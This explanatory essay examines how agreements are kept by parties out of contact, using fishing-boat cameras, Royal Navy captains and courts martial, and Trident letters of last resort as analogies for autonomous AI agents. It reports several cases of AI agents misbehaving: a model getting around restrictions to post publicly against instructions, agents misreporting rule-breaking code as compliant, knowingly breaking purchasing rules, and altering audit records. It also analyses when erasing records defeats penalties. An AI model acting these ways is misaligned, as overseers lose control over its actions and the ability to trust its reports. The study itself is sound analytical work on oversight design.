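# Keeping autonomous systems faithful to agreements while they are out of contact

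## What it means to keep an agreement while out of contact

Some agreements have to hold while one party cannot see or speak to the other. Navies faced this problem in the age of sail, and it arose again with missile submarines and deep-space probes. It now also arises with AI agents, because people leave them to work alone for hours or days. These agents are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line.

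A fishing boat is a simple first case. Skippers who fish with hook and line off Canada's Pacific coast agree to log their catch, including the fish they throw back, and they can carry cameras instead of a human observer. According to *The commercial groundfish integration program*, by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the cameras, a GPS receiver and sensors on the fishing gear record the trip, and the crew must hold each fish they release against a measuring board in clear view of a camera. After landing, a monitoring company takes the hard drive, and an audit compares 10% of the logbook with the footage and the dockside count. If the log passes, it becomes the official record of the catch. If it fails, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the video, and McElderry's *Electronic Monitoring* lists delays and a compulsory observer as other possible consequences. In McElderry's example,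 the log for one set of the gear recorded 34 halibut and 15 sablefish released, while the video showed 35 and 50.

The fisheries department is the *principal* here, meaning the person or body on whose behalf a system acts and to whom it answers. Skippers fish on their own account, so the department is their principal only for the logbook. The skipper's promise to keep an honest log is a *commitment*, an undertaking that a party gives before contact ends and that should bind its conduct afterwards. An order that an officer accepts and a condition that a user sets for an AI agent are also commitments.

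A *preloaded rule* is an instruction that travels with the system and fixes what to do under stated conditions, like the sealed orders aboard a missile submarine. A *default action* is what the system does when no instruction arrives, such as a spacecraft entering safe mode. *Expiry* is a limit after which a permission lapses unless somebody renews it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, with explicit limits on time and resources in each contract, although halting a model mid-step would still need help from the company that serves it. An *audit on return* is the principal's check of past conduct once contact resumes. It depends on records, and a record is *tamper-evident* if interference leaves a trace, as it does with a paper seal over a jar lid. Tamper resistance, like that of a padlock, is meant to prevent interference.

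### Unreachable and unattended

A system is out of contact when nobody can instruct it or observe it in time to affect what it does. This covers two situations that people often confuse. In the first, no usable channel exists, or signals take too long to matter. In the second, the channel works but nobody is watching it, and "unattended" is the better word. The fishing boat is unattended. It reports its departure and return, and somebody could presumably call it in between, but nobody looks at the footage until the trip is over. An AI agent working overnight is usually unattended too.

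*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes human oversight depend on being able to monitor an agent in real time and to override it. The principal can do neither with an unreachable system, and could do both with an unattended one but isn't doing so. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it. The principal can resume monitoring an unattended system, but oversight of an unreachable one depends entirely on what the principal arranged beforehand and can check later.

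*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions called for a public post, so the model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that cut it off from the outside, then posted publicly. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The company calls this use "monitored", which shows why the words "in time" matter in the definition. OpenAI then paused access to the model and added an automated monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

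Such a monitor needs a communication channel, so it would not work on a system that is out of contact. It also needs someone to answer its alerts. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator that uses AI to detect violations. They find that partial investment can produce congestion instead of deterrence, particularly where people must review the flagged cases and there are too few reviewers.

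### Why absence makes an agreement hard to keep

Contracts have gaps even between parties who meet every day. Tirole (1999) remarks that almost every economist would accept this, since many real contracts are vague about important points or omit them. Nobody can write down every contingency in advance, so much depends on who holds control when something unforeseen happens, as Social Science Space summarises the theory of incomplete contracts. Hart, who shared the 2016 economics prize for work on contracts, came to the subject by asking why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Part of the answer is that an owner gets to decide whatever the contract left open.

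Parties who can talk to each other fill gaps in their agreement by bargaining. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that contracts with AI agents include clauses for renegotiation after unforeseen events, which is sensible for an agent that can reach its principal. When the parties are out of contact, whoever is present has to decide, whether or not anyone meant to give them that right.

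How much time out of contact matters depends on how fast circumstances change. For an AI agent that operates a user's platform account, *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists redesigned interfaces, better agents, new security holes and shifting regulatory expectations as reasons why no contract can settle the agent's permissions in advance. Most of these change over weeks or months, so an agent out of contact for one night faces less change of this kind than a ship away for a year, although it may encounter something unexpected in the first ten minutes.

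Adding clauses to an agreement helps up to a point. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has language models negotiate contracts and then decide whether to perform them. It treats added contingencies as a way to make a contract less likely to break down, but the contracts don't execute themselves, so the models can still choose to break them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) removes that choice with a checkpoint that blocks each action until there is a formal proof that it fits the contract, so even a malicious agent stays within the terms. But the paper concedes that enforcement can't fix an agreement whose terms are wrong. Strict enforcement may even make a bad clause more harmful, because the agent can't depart from it when the principal would have wanted it to.

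A principal who relies on the returning agent's own account may also never learn of a breach. In the coding experiments of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of the solutions disguised a special case as a general rule.

### Four ways to fail

While out of contact, a system can lose the rule, misread it, follow it when it no longer fits the situation, or knowingly break it.

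AI agents can lose a rule they agreed to follow. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs. The software around an agent may also replace the older part of its history with a short summary that omits the rule, a process called compaction.

The best evidence on misreading and knowing breach comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), in which twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions included an environmental regulation that covered large purchases, and certified vendors cost nearly twice as much as the others. Two of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, largely stopped complying when the verb in the regulation changed from "expects" to "recommends". One could say that these models read "recommends" correctly and the drafter was at fault, which is the usual difficulty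 with blaming anyone for a misreading. Knowing breach was far more common. In 96% of the 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and still recommended an uncertified vendor.

Real cases don't always fit a single category. The model that posted publicly had two conflicting instructions, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether it had lost track of the first or overrode it. Identifying the type of failure still matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A reminder helps when a system has lost track of a rule, and clearer wording helps when it has misread one. An expiry date can end a rule that no longer fits the situation. Penalties work only on a party that remembers the rule, understands it and is deciding whether to break it.

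### Fixed rules and discretion

A principal who expects surprises has to decide how tightly to bind the system and how far to trust its judgment, and both tight limits and broad trust have led to serious failures.

Towards the end of the Second World War, the Japanese army posted Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang and ordered him never to surrender, according to the US National Archives' *Onoda of the Jungle* (2023). In February 1945 his superior, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, promised that "whatever happens we'll come back for you", according to HistoryNet. Japan surrendered that summer. Leaflets reached Onoda, but he found mistakes in them and judged them an American plot, The Independent reports. He fought on until March 1974, preying on the islanders to survive, and two of his companions died in clashes. He gave up only when the Japanese government flew Taniguchi to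 Lubang to relieve him in person. Onoda's order had no expiry date, and his insistence on hearing from his own chain of command, though a reasonable defence against forged messages, led him to reject true ones for 29 years.

Discretion led to a worse result in 1842 at Monterey, the capital of Mexican California. According to the California Military Museum, the United States expected its officers at remote Pacific posts to make responsible decisions without consulting Washington. Commodore Thomas ap Catesby Jones, who commanded the Pacific Squadron, mistakenly believed that the two countries were at war and seized the town (Adam Matthew Digital holds a pamphlet of the related papers). The seizure strained relations with Mexico and disrupted talks about buying California, which delayed the American acquisition by several years. A flat rule against taking any port without written word of war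 would have prevented it. Washington recalled Jones, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Long Chase* (1959) notes that he escaped a reprimand for the seizure. Such leniency makes some sense if a navy wants its other captains to keep using their judgment, but it also reduces the penalty for guessing wrong.

Most practical schemes mix the two. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. Inside the envelope the agent acts freely, at its boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must escalate or abstain. The more severe the action, the more confident the agent must be that the action falls inside. An agent that is out of contact has nobody to ask, so it takes the default action in every doubtful case, and the choice of default matters much more than it would in contact.

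### When a penalty is enough

For knowing breach, economists have a standard condition, which Okamoto and colleagues trace to Gary Becker's work of 1968. Suppose that breaking the rule is worth g to the agent. An audit takes place with probability q. If it does, it finds the breach with probability d, and the agent then suffers a penalty L. A self-interested agent complies when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

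q × d × L ≥ g

If g = 10, q = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the agent has a 20% chance of being penalized, so the penalty L must be at least 50. If the auditors are half as good at finding breaches (d = 0.2), L must be at least 100. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a variant in which an agent that fails the audit also forfeits its gain. In that variant, with d back at 0.4, a penalty of 40 is enough if an honest report costs the same as a misleading one.

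The value of q depends on how many times the agreement is breached. Suppose a fishing trip has 20 sets of the gear and auditors check the log entries for two of them, picked at random. If the skipper falsifies one entry, there is a 10% chance that the auditors check it. If he falsifies ten, the chance that they check at least one is about 76%. Spot checks therefore protect reasonably well against repeated breaches but poorly against a single serious one.

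All of this assumes that the record survives. If the agent can erase it unnoticed, an audit finds nothing, d falls to zero, and no penalty, however large, satisfies the condition. Raising L then backfires because it gives an agent that has already broken the rule a stronger reason to erase the evidence.

Suppose now that the record is tamper-evident and erasure carries its own penalty, M, which the agent suffers if an audit notices the gap, with probability t. An agent that breaks the rule can leave the record alone and face an expected penalty of q × d × L, or erase it and face q × t × M. It will choose the smaller expected penalty, so both must be at least g to deter it. A gap is often easier to notice than a misdeed, so let t = 0.8. M must then be at least 25. If the principal treats a missing log as a clerical lapse and sets M at 20, the expected penalty for erasure is only 8. The agent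 then gains 2 on average by breaking the rule and wiping the record, even with L at 50. Heavy penalties for missing records also punish honest parties whose equipment fails.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar result for a whole population of agents. The danger comes from combining a credible audit, a record the agents can alter and weak detection. Agents that expect no audit have no reason to alter the record, but then the audit deters nothing. The paper's example is a multi-day incident in July 2026, in which AI agents altered records in the mistaken belief that a scorer would check them. They altered parts of about 7% of the records evaluated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

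The condition rests on the strong assumption that the agent weighs costs and benefits and cares about nothing else. In the purchasing experiment, the cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so g was $2,400. With no fine in the prompt, the expected penalty was zero and the condition predicts a breach, but Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the regulation used the word "requires". When the prompt added a fine of $2,400 and an "unlikely" audit, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and the audit "likely". With 25 trials for each setting, these percentages are rough, but the fall is much too large to be noise. It looks as though the small fine led the model to treat breaking the rule as an option it could pay for. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with or without the small fine, so the condition describes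 some models far better than others.

The agent must also have beliefs about q and d to act on, and these may be wrong. Grok's compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt mentioned a fine on another company. Contrary to Becker's account, combinations of q and d with the same expected penalty do not all deter equally. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to earn a score from an imperfect grader, audited some of the answers with a better grader, and fined any excess over the better grader's score. At the same expected fine, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the models' win rate with independent judges by about 4 points, while rare audits with large fines did barely better than none. This may be because a model in training learns from the fines it actually receives. The study also found slight, preliminary evidence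 that models learned to stay just under the threshold of an audit rule they could anticipate.

Finally, L has to matter to the agent making the choice. A skipper pays for the video review. In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid the fine, but several of the models still took it into account.

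## Royal Navy captains under sail: instructions, journals and courts martial

In the eighteenth century, the captain of a British warship in the Caribbean or the Indian Ocean waited months for an answer to any letter he sent home. The Admiralty, the board in London that directed the navy, could neither see what he was doing nor stop him. He had private reasons to stray from his orders, because capturing a merchant ship could make him rich and fighting an enemy warship could kill him. The navy gave him detailed rules before he left and judged him largely on written records after he came back.

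### Orders and standing rules

A captain sailed with written orders for the voyage and a rulebook that applied to every voyage. The Admiralty's *Regulations and Instructions Relating to His Majesty's Service at Sea* of 1731 replaced older orders that had become so confused officers were liable to make mistakes. A captain could enter only the ports his orders named, unless "inevitable Necessity" drove him elsewhere. On a cruising station he had to stay at sea for the full time ordered. If an accident brought him in early, he had to explain why in writing and sail again as soon as the ship had what it needed.

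Orders could become outdated while a ship was out of the Admiralty's reach, so the rulebook let a senior officer on the spot replace them. A captain who met a senior officer abroad had to show him his orders and obey any new ones. The officer was to divert him only if the service absolutely required it, and had to send London a copy of the new orders with his reasons. Some powers also expired. A commission to hold courts martial, for example, lasted only as long as the expedition.

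Other rules dealt with the temptation of money. A convoy's escort could not leave sight of its merchant ships to chase another vessel, however valuable, or take money from the merchant ships' masters. When a captain captured a ship, his men had to spike its hatches shut at once and leave the cargo untouched until an Admiralty court had ruled on it.

The navy's criminal code was the Articles of War, which rested on Parliament's *Navy Act 1661* until a new Act replaced it in 1749. Captains had to display the articles in public parts of the ship and have them read to the crew once a month. This helped everyone remember the rules and let the crew know which ones bound their captain. A captain in a fleet also carried the Fighting Instructions, printed tactical orders that generally kept the ships in a single line so that each could fire its broadside.

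### Journals and pay

From the day he joined the ship, the captain kept a journal of its noon position, changes in wind and weather, and anything that concerned the ship or its stores. Every six months he sent a copy to the Admiralty. At the end of the voyage he delivered a signed copy there and another to the Navy Office, which handled ships and pay. Each lieutenant kept his own journal and delivered it to the same two offices. The master, who navigated the ship, handed in a journal and the log book. Even a midshipman had to produce regular journals to receive a midshipman's pay.

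A captain who wanted to claim a false headwind therefore needed his lieutenants and his master to record the same one. Lieutenants often copied from the ship's log, however, so agreement between journals is weaker evidence than it looks. The journals also recorded where a ship had been better than they recorded why. Three of them could agree on the wind and the position at noon but contain nothing about why the captain had turned away from a sail at dusk.

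The Admiralty tied pay to all this paperwork. A captain received no wages until its secretary and four other offices had certified that they had no objection to him. He also had to pay for any damage caused by his neglect. If the damage came to light after the ship had paid off, the money came out of his half-pay, the retainer for officers without a ship. The boatswain and the gunner also had to wait for their pay until their accounts cleared. They had to make any complaint about other officers' use of the stores before the ship's pay day, while the board could still withhold the money.

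An office that had not received its papers could withhold its certificate, so the captain bore the consequences of any gap in the records. But the four other offices dealt with ships and pay, food, guns and the care of the sick. This check was therefore strongest on supplies such as beef and cordage, while courts martial judged how a captain had fought.

### Courts martial and the loss of a ship

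A court martial sat in the most public part of a ship, and other naval officers judged the case. The accused received a copy of the charge beforehand, witnesses testified on oath, and the youngest officer voted first, presumably so that his seniors could not sway him. The sentence, affidavits and minutes went to London, so the Admiralty could review the court's conduct as well as the captain's.

By custom, the navy held such a trial whenever it lost a ship, even if nobody suspected the captain of wrongdoing. The storeship *Wager* is a famous example of what a trial could miss. It sailed for the Pacific in 1740 and ran onto rocks off Patagonia in May 1741. Under the 1731 rules, men stayed in pay after a wreck while they remained to save what they could, but many of the crew believed that their pay and the captain's authority had ended with the ship. Captain David Cheap fatally shot a midshipman,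 and most of the survivors later left Cheap behind and made for Brazil in a boat. Their leading figure, the gunner John Bulkeley, had kept a journal, which he published in 1743 as part of his defence. The court met in 1746 and examined only how the ship was wrecked, not the shooting or the mutiny. It reprimanded one lieutenant.

The captain's authority had in effect ended when his ship was wrecked, which nobody had intended and which was when he most needed to give orders. Parliament's *Articles of War* of 1749 let officers keep their powers after a wreck until the navy discharged the crew, moved them to another ship or held its customary inquiry. Men who had behaved well continued to be paid.

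### Allen's explanation

The economist Douglas Allen, in *The British Navy Rules* (2002), asks why captains with so much freedom fought as hard as they did. A captain knew far more than the Admiralty about what had happened at sea, and he could blame almost anything on the weather. If he missed the enemy, he might have been unlucky or hunting merchant ships a hundred miles away. The Admiralty could not tell which from the results alone, and Allen argues that several odd-looking rules made up for this.

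Prize money gave captains a share of the value of what they captured. HMS Psyche's *Prize Money in the Royal Navy 1793-1815*, citing the economist Daniel Benjamin, puts the average prize at £2,300, of which a commander would get £575. A few captains earned far more. Two received about £65,000 each for the Spanish treasure ship *Hermione*, taken in 1762. Prize money encouraged captains to stay at sea, but it also drew them towards weak, rich targets and away from dull duties like blockade.

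The threat of unemployment had the opposite effect. The navy had more captains than ships, so a captain who displeased the Admiralty could lose his command and his chance of prizes to another man and be left ashore on half-pay. In Allen's account, patronage was also useful, though it looks like favouritism. Admirals received a share of the prize money won by ships under them and needed captains who would fight, so they had good reason to promote able men they knew.

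British tactics made it hard for a captain to shirk. In a line of battle, the admiral and the neighbouring ships could see who hung back. The British also preferred to attack from upwind, where a ship could sail down on the enemy but could not easily retreat. If it lost its masts, it drifted towards the enemy's guns. Junior officers were watching too. The navy often promoted a first lieutenant after a victory, so a captain who avoided battle deprived his own second-in-command of a chance of promotion.

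The political scientist Henry Farrell (2005), in *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, objects to the way Allen explains the navy's rules as an efficient solution to its monitoring problems. A rule can survive through habit, or because it suits powerful people, and an economist can find a use for nearly any rule that lasted. The French also fought in line and paid prize money, so those two rules cannot by themselves explain why the British usually won. McCloskey (2013), in *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement*, makes the related complaint that Allen's later book builds a theory around measurement but measures too little.

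*Learning by dying* (2007) offers a rival explanation. It reports that the rate at which British captains died in combat fell by 98% between 1660 and 1815, while the navy's success in battle rose, and attributes this to the experience commanders gained in a long run of wars, together with unusually large financial rewards. The fall in deaths complicates Allen's case, because a captain who expects to survive a battle has less to gain by avoiding it, so penalties that had once been too weak might then have been enough. The economic historians O'Brien and Duran doubt that skill, bravery and incentives together come close to explaining the success of a navy that was the largest in the world by 1815.

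Allen's view of patronage has more support. Voth and Xu, in *Patronage for Productivity*, followed more than 5,800 officers promoted between 1690 and 1849 and found that those with family ties to the top of the navy did better in battle than those without. But the results varied greatly with the admiral who made the promotions.

### The trial of Admiral Byng

Keeping the line of battle made captains easier to judge, but it could also lose a battle. Off Toulon in 1744, Admiral Thomas Mathews left the line to attack, while his second-in-command, Richard Lestock, hung back and later defended himself by saying that the signal for the line was still flying. The fleet won nothing. Courts martial dismissed Mathews from the navy and acquitted Lestock, so other admirals could conclude that keeping the line was safer for their careers than leaving it to attack.

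Twelve years later the Admiralty sent Admiral John Byng to relieve the British garrison on Minorca, which the French were besieging. Two fleets of almost equal numbers met on 20 May 1756. According to HistoryNet, the French battered the leading British ships while others, including Byng's flagship, never came within effective range. His flag captain urged him to bear down on the enemy. Byng pointed to the signal for the line and said he meant to avoid Mathews's misfortune of attacking with a scattered force. After consulting his senior captains, he sailed back to Gibraltar. Historic UK's *Admiral John Byng* notes that he landed no more troops on Minorca, which fell to the French.

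The charge came under Article 12, which covered anyone who through cowardice, negligence or disaffection failed to "do his utmost to take or destroy every ship" he had a duty to engage (*1776RN Articles of War*). The 1749 Act had made death the only penalty. *Today in Naval History*, a weak source because it is an enthusiasts' forum, attributes the mandatory death penalty to a wish for fairness, after the navy had executed a junior lieutenant and members of Parliament suspected that a senior officer would have got off lightly.

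Thirteen officers tried Byng for a month. They cleared him of cowardice and disaffection but found that he had "failed to do his utmost", according to The Gazette's *This month in history*. That left negligence, for which death was the only sentence the law allowed. History Today's *The Execution of Admiral Byng* records that the officers unanimously recommended mercy. George II refused it, and a firing squad shot Byng on 14 March 1757. Doubts about the sentence had reached the country's senior judges, whose report is printed with Fearne's official record in *The trial of the Honourable Admiral John Byng*.

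"Utmost" is a hard standard to apply to a decision made a thousand miles away. Byng had to weigh his damaged ships against the garrison's chances without knowing how the siege would end, while his judges knew that the island had fallen. He had still made real mistakes. *Tragedy at Sea*, the Washington Examiner's review of Chris Ware's biography, emphasizes his passivity after the battle, when he had time to think and no longer had to manage the line of battle.

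A Victorian account on Dickens Journals Online repeats the allegation that somebody altered Byng's dispatches before they appeared in the official Gazette, to make him look like a coward. If so, the tampering was on the side of the government, which was the principal, and no rule about captains' journals guarded against that.

Voltaire joked that the English shot an admiral from time to time to encourage the others, and the historian George Yagi, in *To Encourage the Others* (2018), thinks it worked. Voth and Xu (2020), in *Encouraging Others*, tested this with data that include 963 courts martial. Byng's relatives in the navy fought markedly better after his death, and so did captains related to other convicted officers. But officers with other important connections improved little. The men who improved seem to have done so because they had lost a protector and now had to earn their advancement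 in battle. The finding doesn't rule out a wider effect, since comparing relatives with everyone else would not reveal a fear that spread evenly through the navy.

### How well the penalties deterred

In a fleet battle, the navy best satisfied the deterrence condition set out earlier. A trial was likely. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nelson and Court Martial Tradition* (1929) reports that a court martial followed nearly every important British naval battle in the century before Nelson. There were many witnesses, and the penalty could be death. Two captains were shot for failing to support Admiral Benbow against the French in 1702.

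The condition was much harder to meet for a ship alone. Suppose the captain of a convoy escort sees an average prize, worth £575 to him, and thinks he has a 10% chance of being caught and punished if he leaves his merchant ships to chase it. To deter him, the penalty must cost him at least £5,750. Losing his wages for the voyage would be far too small a penalty, so the threat had to be the loss of his career and any future prizes.

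Mistaken convictions weaken deterrence further, because a captain who may suffer for honest bad luck has less reason to behave well. If e is the chance that a trial punishes a captain who did his duty, the condition becomes:

q × (d − e) × L ≥ g

Suppose a trial is certain and the court convicts 60% of shirkers. If it never convicts a dutiful captain, the penalty must be at least 1.7 times the gain from shirking to deter it. If it also convicts 40% of dutiful captains, the penalty must be at least five times the gain. Wrongful convictions also lead captains to do whatever is easiest to defend, as Byng did when he kept his line. The trials of captains after victories were a warning sign, because it is difficult to see any fault in many of those captains, according to the U.S. Naval Institute essay.

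Raising the penalty doesn't solve this, because judges may stop convicting if they think the sentence is too harsh. In 1779 Parliament amended the Act to let courts choose a lesser punishment under Article 12.

Each penalty also worked only on a man who cared about it. Withholding wages meant little to Byng, whose father had been ennobled for his naval services. The prospect of promotion strongly motivated lieutenants but mattered less to full captains, who rose to admiral by seniority if they lived long enough. Captains did still need the Admiralty's favour to get a ship. Almost everyone feared death, but a captain who fought hard to avoid execution risked being killed in battle.

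Before Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson told his captains that if they couldn't see or understand his signals, they could not go far wrong by laying their ships alongside an enemy. This default left each captain free to choose his target, and anyone in the fleet could see whether he had followed it.

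## Nuclear missile submarines: sealed orders for a commander who hears nothing

A captain under sail was out of contact because letters travelled slowly, but the commander of a nuclear missile submarine is mostly out of contact deliberately, to avoid being found and sunk by an enemy. Britain always keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol in the deep ocean. If a nuclear attack wiped out the government, there might be nobody left to give that submarine an order, so each prime minister writes one in advance and seals it.

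### Listening without answering

Very low frequency radio waves penetrate seawater to some depth, so a submerged submarine can receive messages. Byline Times' *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (2026) places Britain's two stations for these signals near Rugby and Carlisle. Replying is more dangerous because a transmission could give away the submarine's position. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains that a missile submarine would break radio silence only if it could no longer do its main job. Gower is a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later handled nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence. He writes that the navy could not tolerate any procedure that required a reply.

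The government can't tell at the time whether a message has reached the submarine, which makes a firing order hard to take back. A prime minister who orders a launch for six o'clock and has second thoughts at five cannot be sure that the cancellation will get through. Nobody can redirect or destroy a missile in flight. Gower writes that advisers would urge a doubtful prime minister to delay the order until the last safe moment.

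Only the prime minister, or a deputy named for the purpose by the prime minister, can authorise a launch. Two operators handle the coded message at every stage, and two officers on the submarine, neither of them the commander, check that it is genuine. Since 1994 the missiles have had no targets set in peacetime, and the submarine normally needs several days' notice to fire. The navy often sends practice firing orders under separate codes. Gower says that none has failed to arrive in 50 years, though he helped to manage the system.

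These arrangements work only if a minister survives. In the 1960s, when the Royal Air Force carried Britain's nuclear weapons, the head of Bomber Command could order retaliation on his own responsibility if an attack had already landed and no minister had given the order. Bombers had to take off within minutes to survive, and then had fuel for only a few hours. A submarine can wait, so officials in the 1980s saw no need to give the navy's commander-in-chief the same power and relied on the prime minister's sealed letter instead.

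The letter is also the reason British submarines have no launch locks, which block a weapon's use until headquarters sends a code. The United States fits them to many of its weapons, but a British commander acting on a dead prime minister's letter would have nobody to ask for the code. Each British submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch. The main safeguard against a rogue launch is the crew. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), several officers must work together to fire, and others on board would probably stop them if no proper order had come.

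### From the briefing to the safe

The whole procedure was secret until 2008, when the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, helped the BBC make a radio documentary called *The Human Button*. Public knowledge of the procedure now comes from a few official papers, former officials such as Gower, and interviews by journalists and historians, especially Peter Hennessy.

The first steps are well supported. Gower confirms that Cabinet Office staff brief each new prime minister on the options soon after he or she takes office. Lord Guthrie, then head of the armed forces, briefed Tony Blair on the weapons in 1997 and remembered that Blair "went quite quiet", according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. Gower also confirms that the prime minister then writes to the commander of each of the four submarines,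 and adds that only the sitting prime minister knows the letters' contents. Press and specialist accounts describe the letters as handwritten and identical.

Each letter goes into a safe inside another safe. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* includes a news agency photograph of a commander beside the safe on HMS *Vigilant*.

The best evidence on when to open the letter dates from the time of Polaris, the missile that British submarines carried before Trident. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* quotes a declassified brief that officials wrote in 1983 in case the general election produced a new prime minister. Each submarine then carried two relevant envelopes. The commander was to open the first if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. It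 held instructions from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet, the admiral in charge of the navy's ships, setting the conditions for opening the second, which was from the prime minister. The article implies that today's submarines still carry both envelopes, but its evidence is the 1983 brief. For the Trident era, Gower says only that the commander must complete a long process with many stages before opening the letter.

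The account of the most famous of those stages comes from Hennessy. The Independent reported him as saying that the commander's final check is to tune in to *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, and that he opens the orders after a "highly secret number of days" without it. In a later book, which the physicist James Acton quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), Hennessy called it one of the very last tests. Other writers have often repeated the story, apparently without a second source. The BBC closed Radio 4's long-wave service, which could be received far out to sea, in early summer 2026. If the navy did use the test, it has presumably found a substitute.

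The prime minister's letter can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. This list also depends on interviews, and the versions differ. An unnamed "veteran nuclear planner" gave Hennessy a list that counted the United States and Australia as separate options and left out the instruction not to retaliate. The War Zone adds that a prime minister can combine several options.

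In July 2026 a journalist used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Ministry of Defence for any documents that showed whether such a list was real. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the ministry searched and found none. The list could still be real, because the Cabinet Office administers the letters and gives the briefing. The ministry suggested asking there.

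When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the old letters, reportedly without opening them. The ministry confirmed in 2015 that it keeps a letter only until a later version replaces it, and the Cabinet Office said it held none from earlier prime ministers.

According to the 1983 brief, Margaret Thatcher's instructions would lapse if she lost office, but nobody can replace the letter on a submarine while it is on patrol. Naval Gazing reports that Blair was irritated to learn that one submarine had sailed with a letter from his predecessor, John Major. Patrols in 2022 lasted about 130 days. If one patrol follows directly on another, a departing prime minister's letter stays at sea for an average of 65 days after he or she leaves office. Liz Truss held office for 50 days that year, so the chance that a submarine sailed with a letter from her was at most about 38%. A radio signal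 could presumably cancel an old letter, but sending new orders by radio would reveal them to the people who encode and decode the message.

### Judging from silence

An officer can check that a firing order is genuine, but he can't tell from silence alone whether his country has been destroyed, a transmitter has failed, or the submarine's own receiver has failed. A spacecraft's command-loss timer, described in the next section, also acts on silence, but the consequences of a mistake are much smaller.

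Silence is weaker evidence of an attack the more often it happens for innocent reasons. Suppose the chance of a devastating attack in a given period is one in a million, and faults silence the naval broadcasts in one period in 10,000. A commander who hears nothing should then put the chance of an attack at only about 1%, because faults are a hundred times more common. If he also checks a civilian station that fails by chance one time in a hundred, and it is silent too, the chance of an attack rises to about 50%. If a third source, as reliable as the civilian station, is also silent, the chance rises to about 99%.

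Requiring three checks works only if they fail independently. If all three use the same faulty aerial, the second and third add nothing. A BBC programme would be a useful check because it doesn't depend on the navy's transmitters, though a national power cut could take both off the air. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. The report is hard to believe if the Radio 4 test takes days and comes after naval broadcasts have also stopped.

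A false alarm could lead a commander to attack a country that had done nothing, and so start the war he thought had already happened. If he misses a real attack, Britain is no worse off than it already was, and he can still act later because the submarine remains hidden. Let P be the commander's estimate of the chance that the attack was real, B the value of retaliating if it was, and C the harm of retaliating if it was not. He should fire only if:

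P × B ≥ (1 − P) × C

If acting wrongly would do a thousand times as much harm as acting rightly would do good, the commander has to be at least 99.9% sure before acting. The Polaris procedure fits this reasoning well. Four hours of silence was enough for him to open an envelope of instructions, which would do almost no harm if it was a mistake, but the prime minister's envelope had further conditions.

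Silence may also mean that the government has survived but can't transmit. A smaller attack could destroy the main stations, or damage electronics across the country, and leave a minister alive with no working link. The commander would then follow a letter while someone with the authority to overrule it was trying to reach him. He could also wrongly conclude that the government has survived. A reader of Naval Gazing joked about Russia running a fake Radio 4 to keep the submarine waiting, but a commander who treats an ordinary broadcast as proof of survival does need some way to tell whether it is real.

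### An order that nobody can audit

According to Gower, an independent body in the Ministry of Defence analyses every patrol and has records going back to 1968. It can work out how reliably a submarine received its broadcasts, but it has no access to the letter. Only the prime minister knows what the letter orders, and officials destroy it when the prime minister leaves office. If a commander ever acted on such a letter, there might be no government left to check whether he had followed it.

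Deterrence doesn't require anyone to know what the letter says. Gower argues that an enemy has to allow for retaliation whatever the prime minister has written. Let r be the enemy's estimate of the chance that the letter orders retaliation and the crew carries it out, L the enemy's loss from retaliation, and g its gain from attacking. Under the penalty condition used earlier, the enemy holds back when r × L ≥ g. If L is a hundred times g, r needs to be only 1%. Like deterrence in general, this assumes that the enemy weighs the odds calmly.

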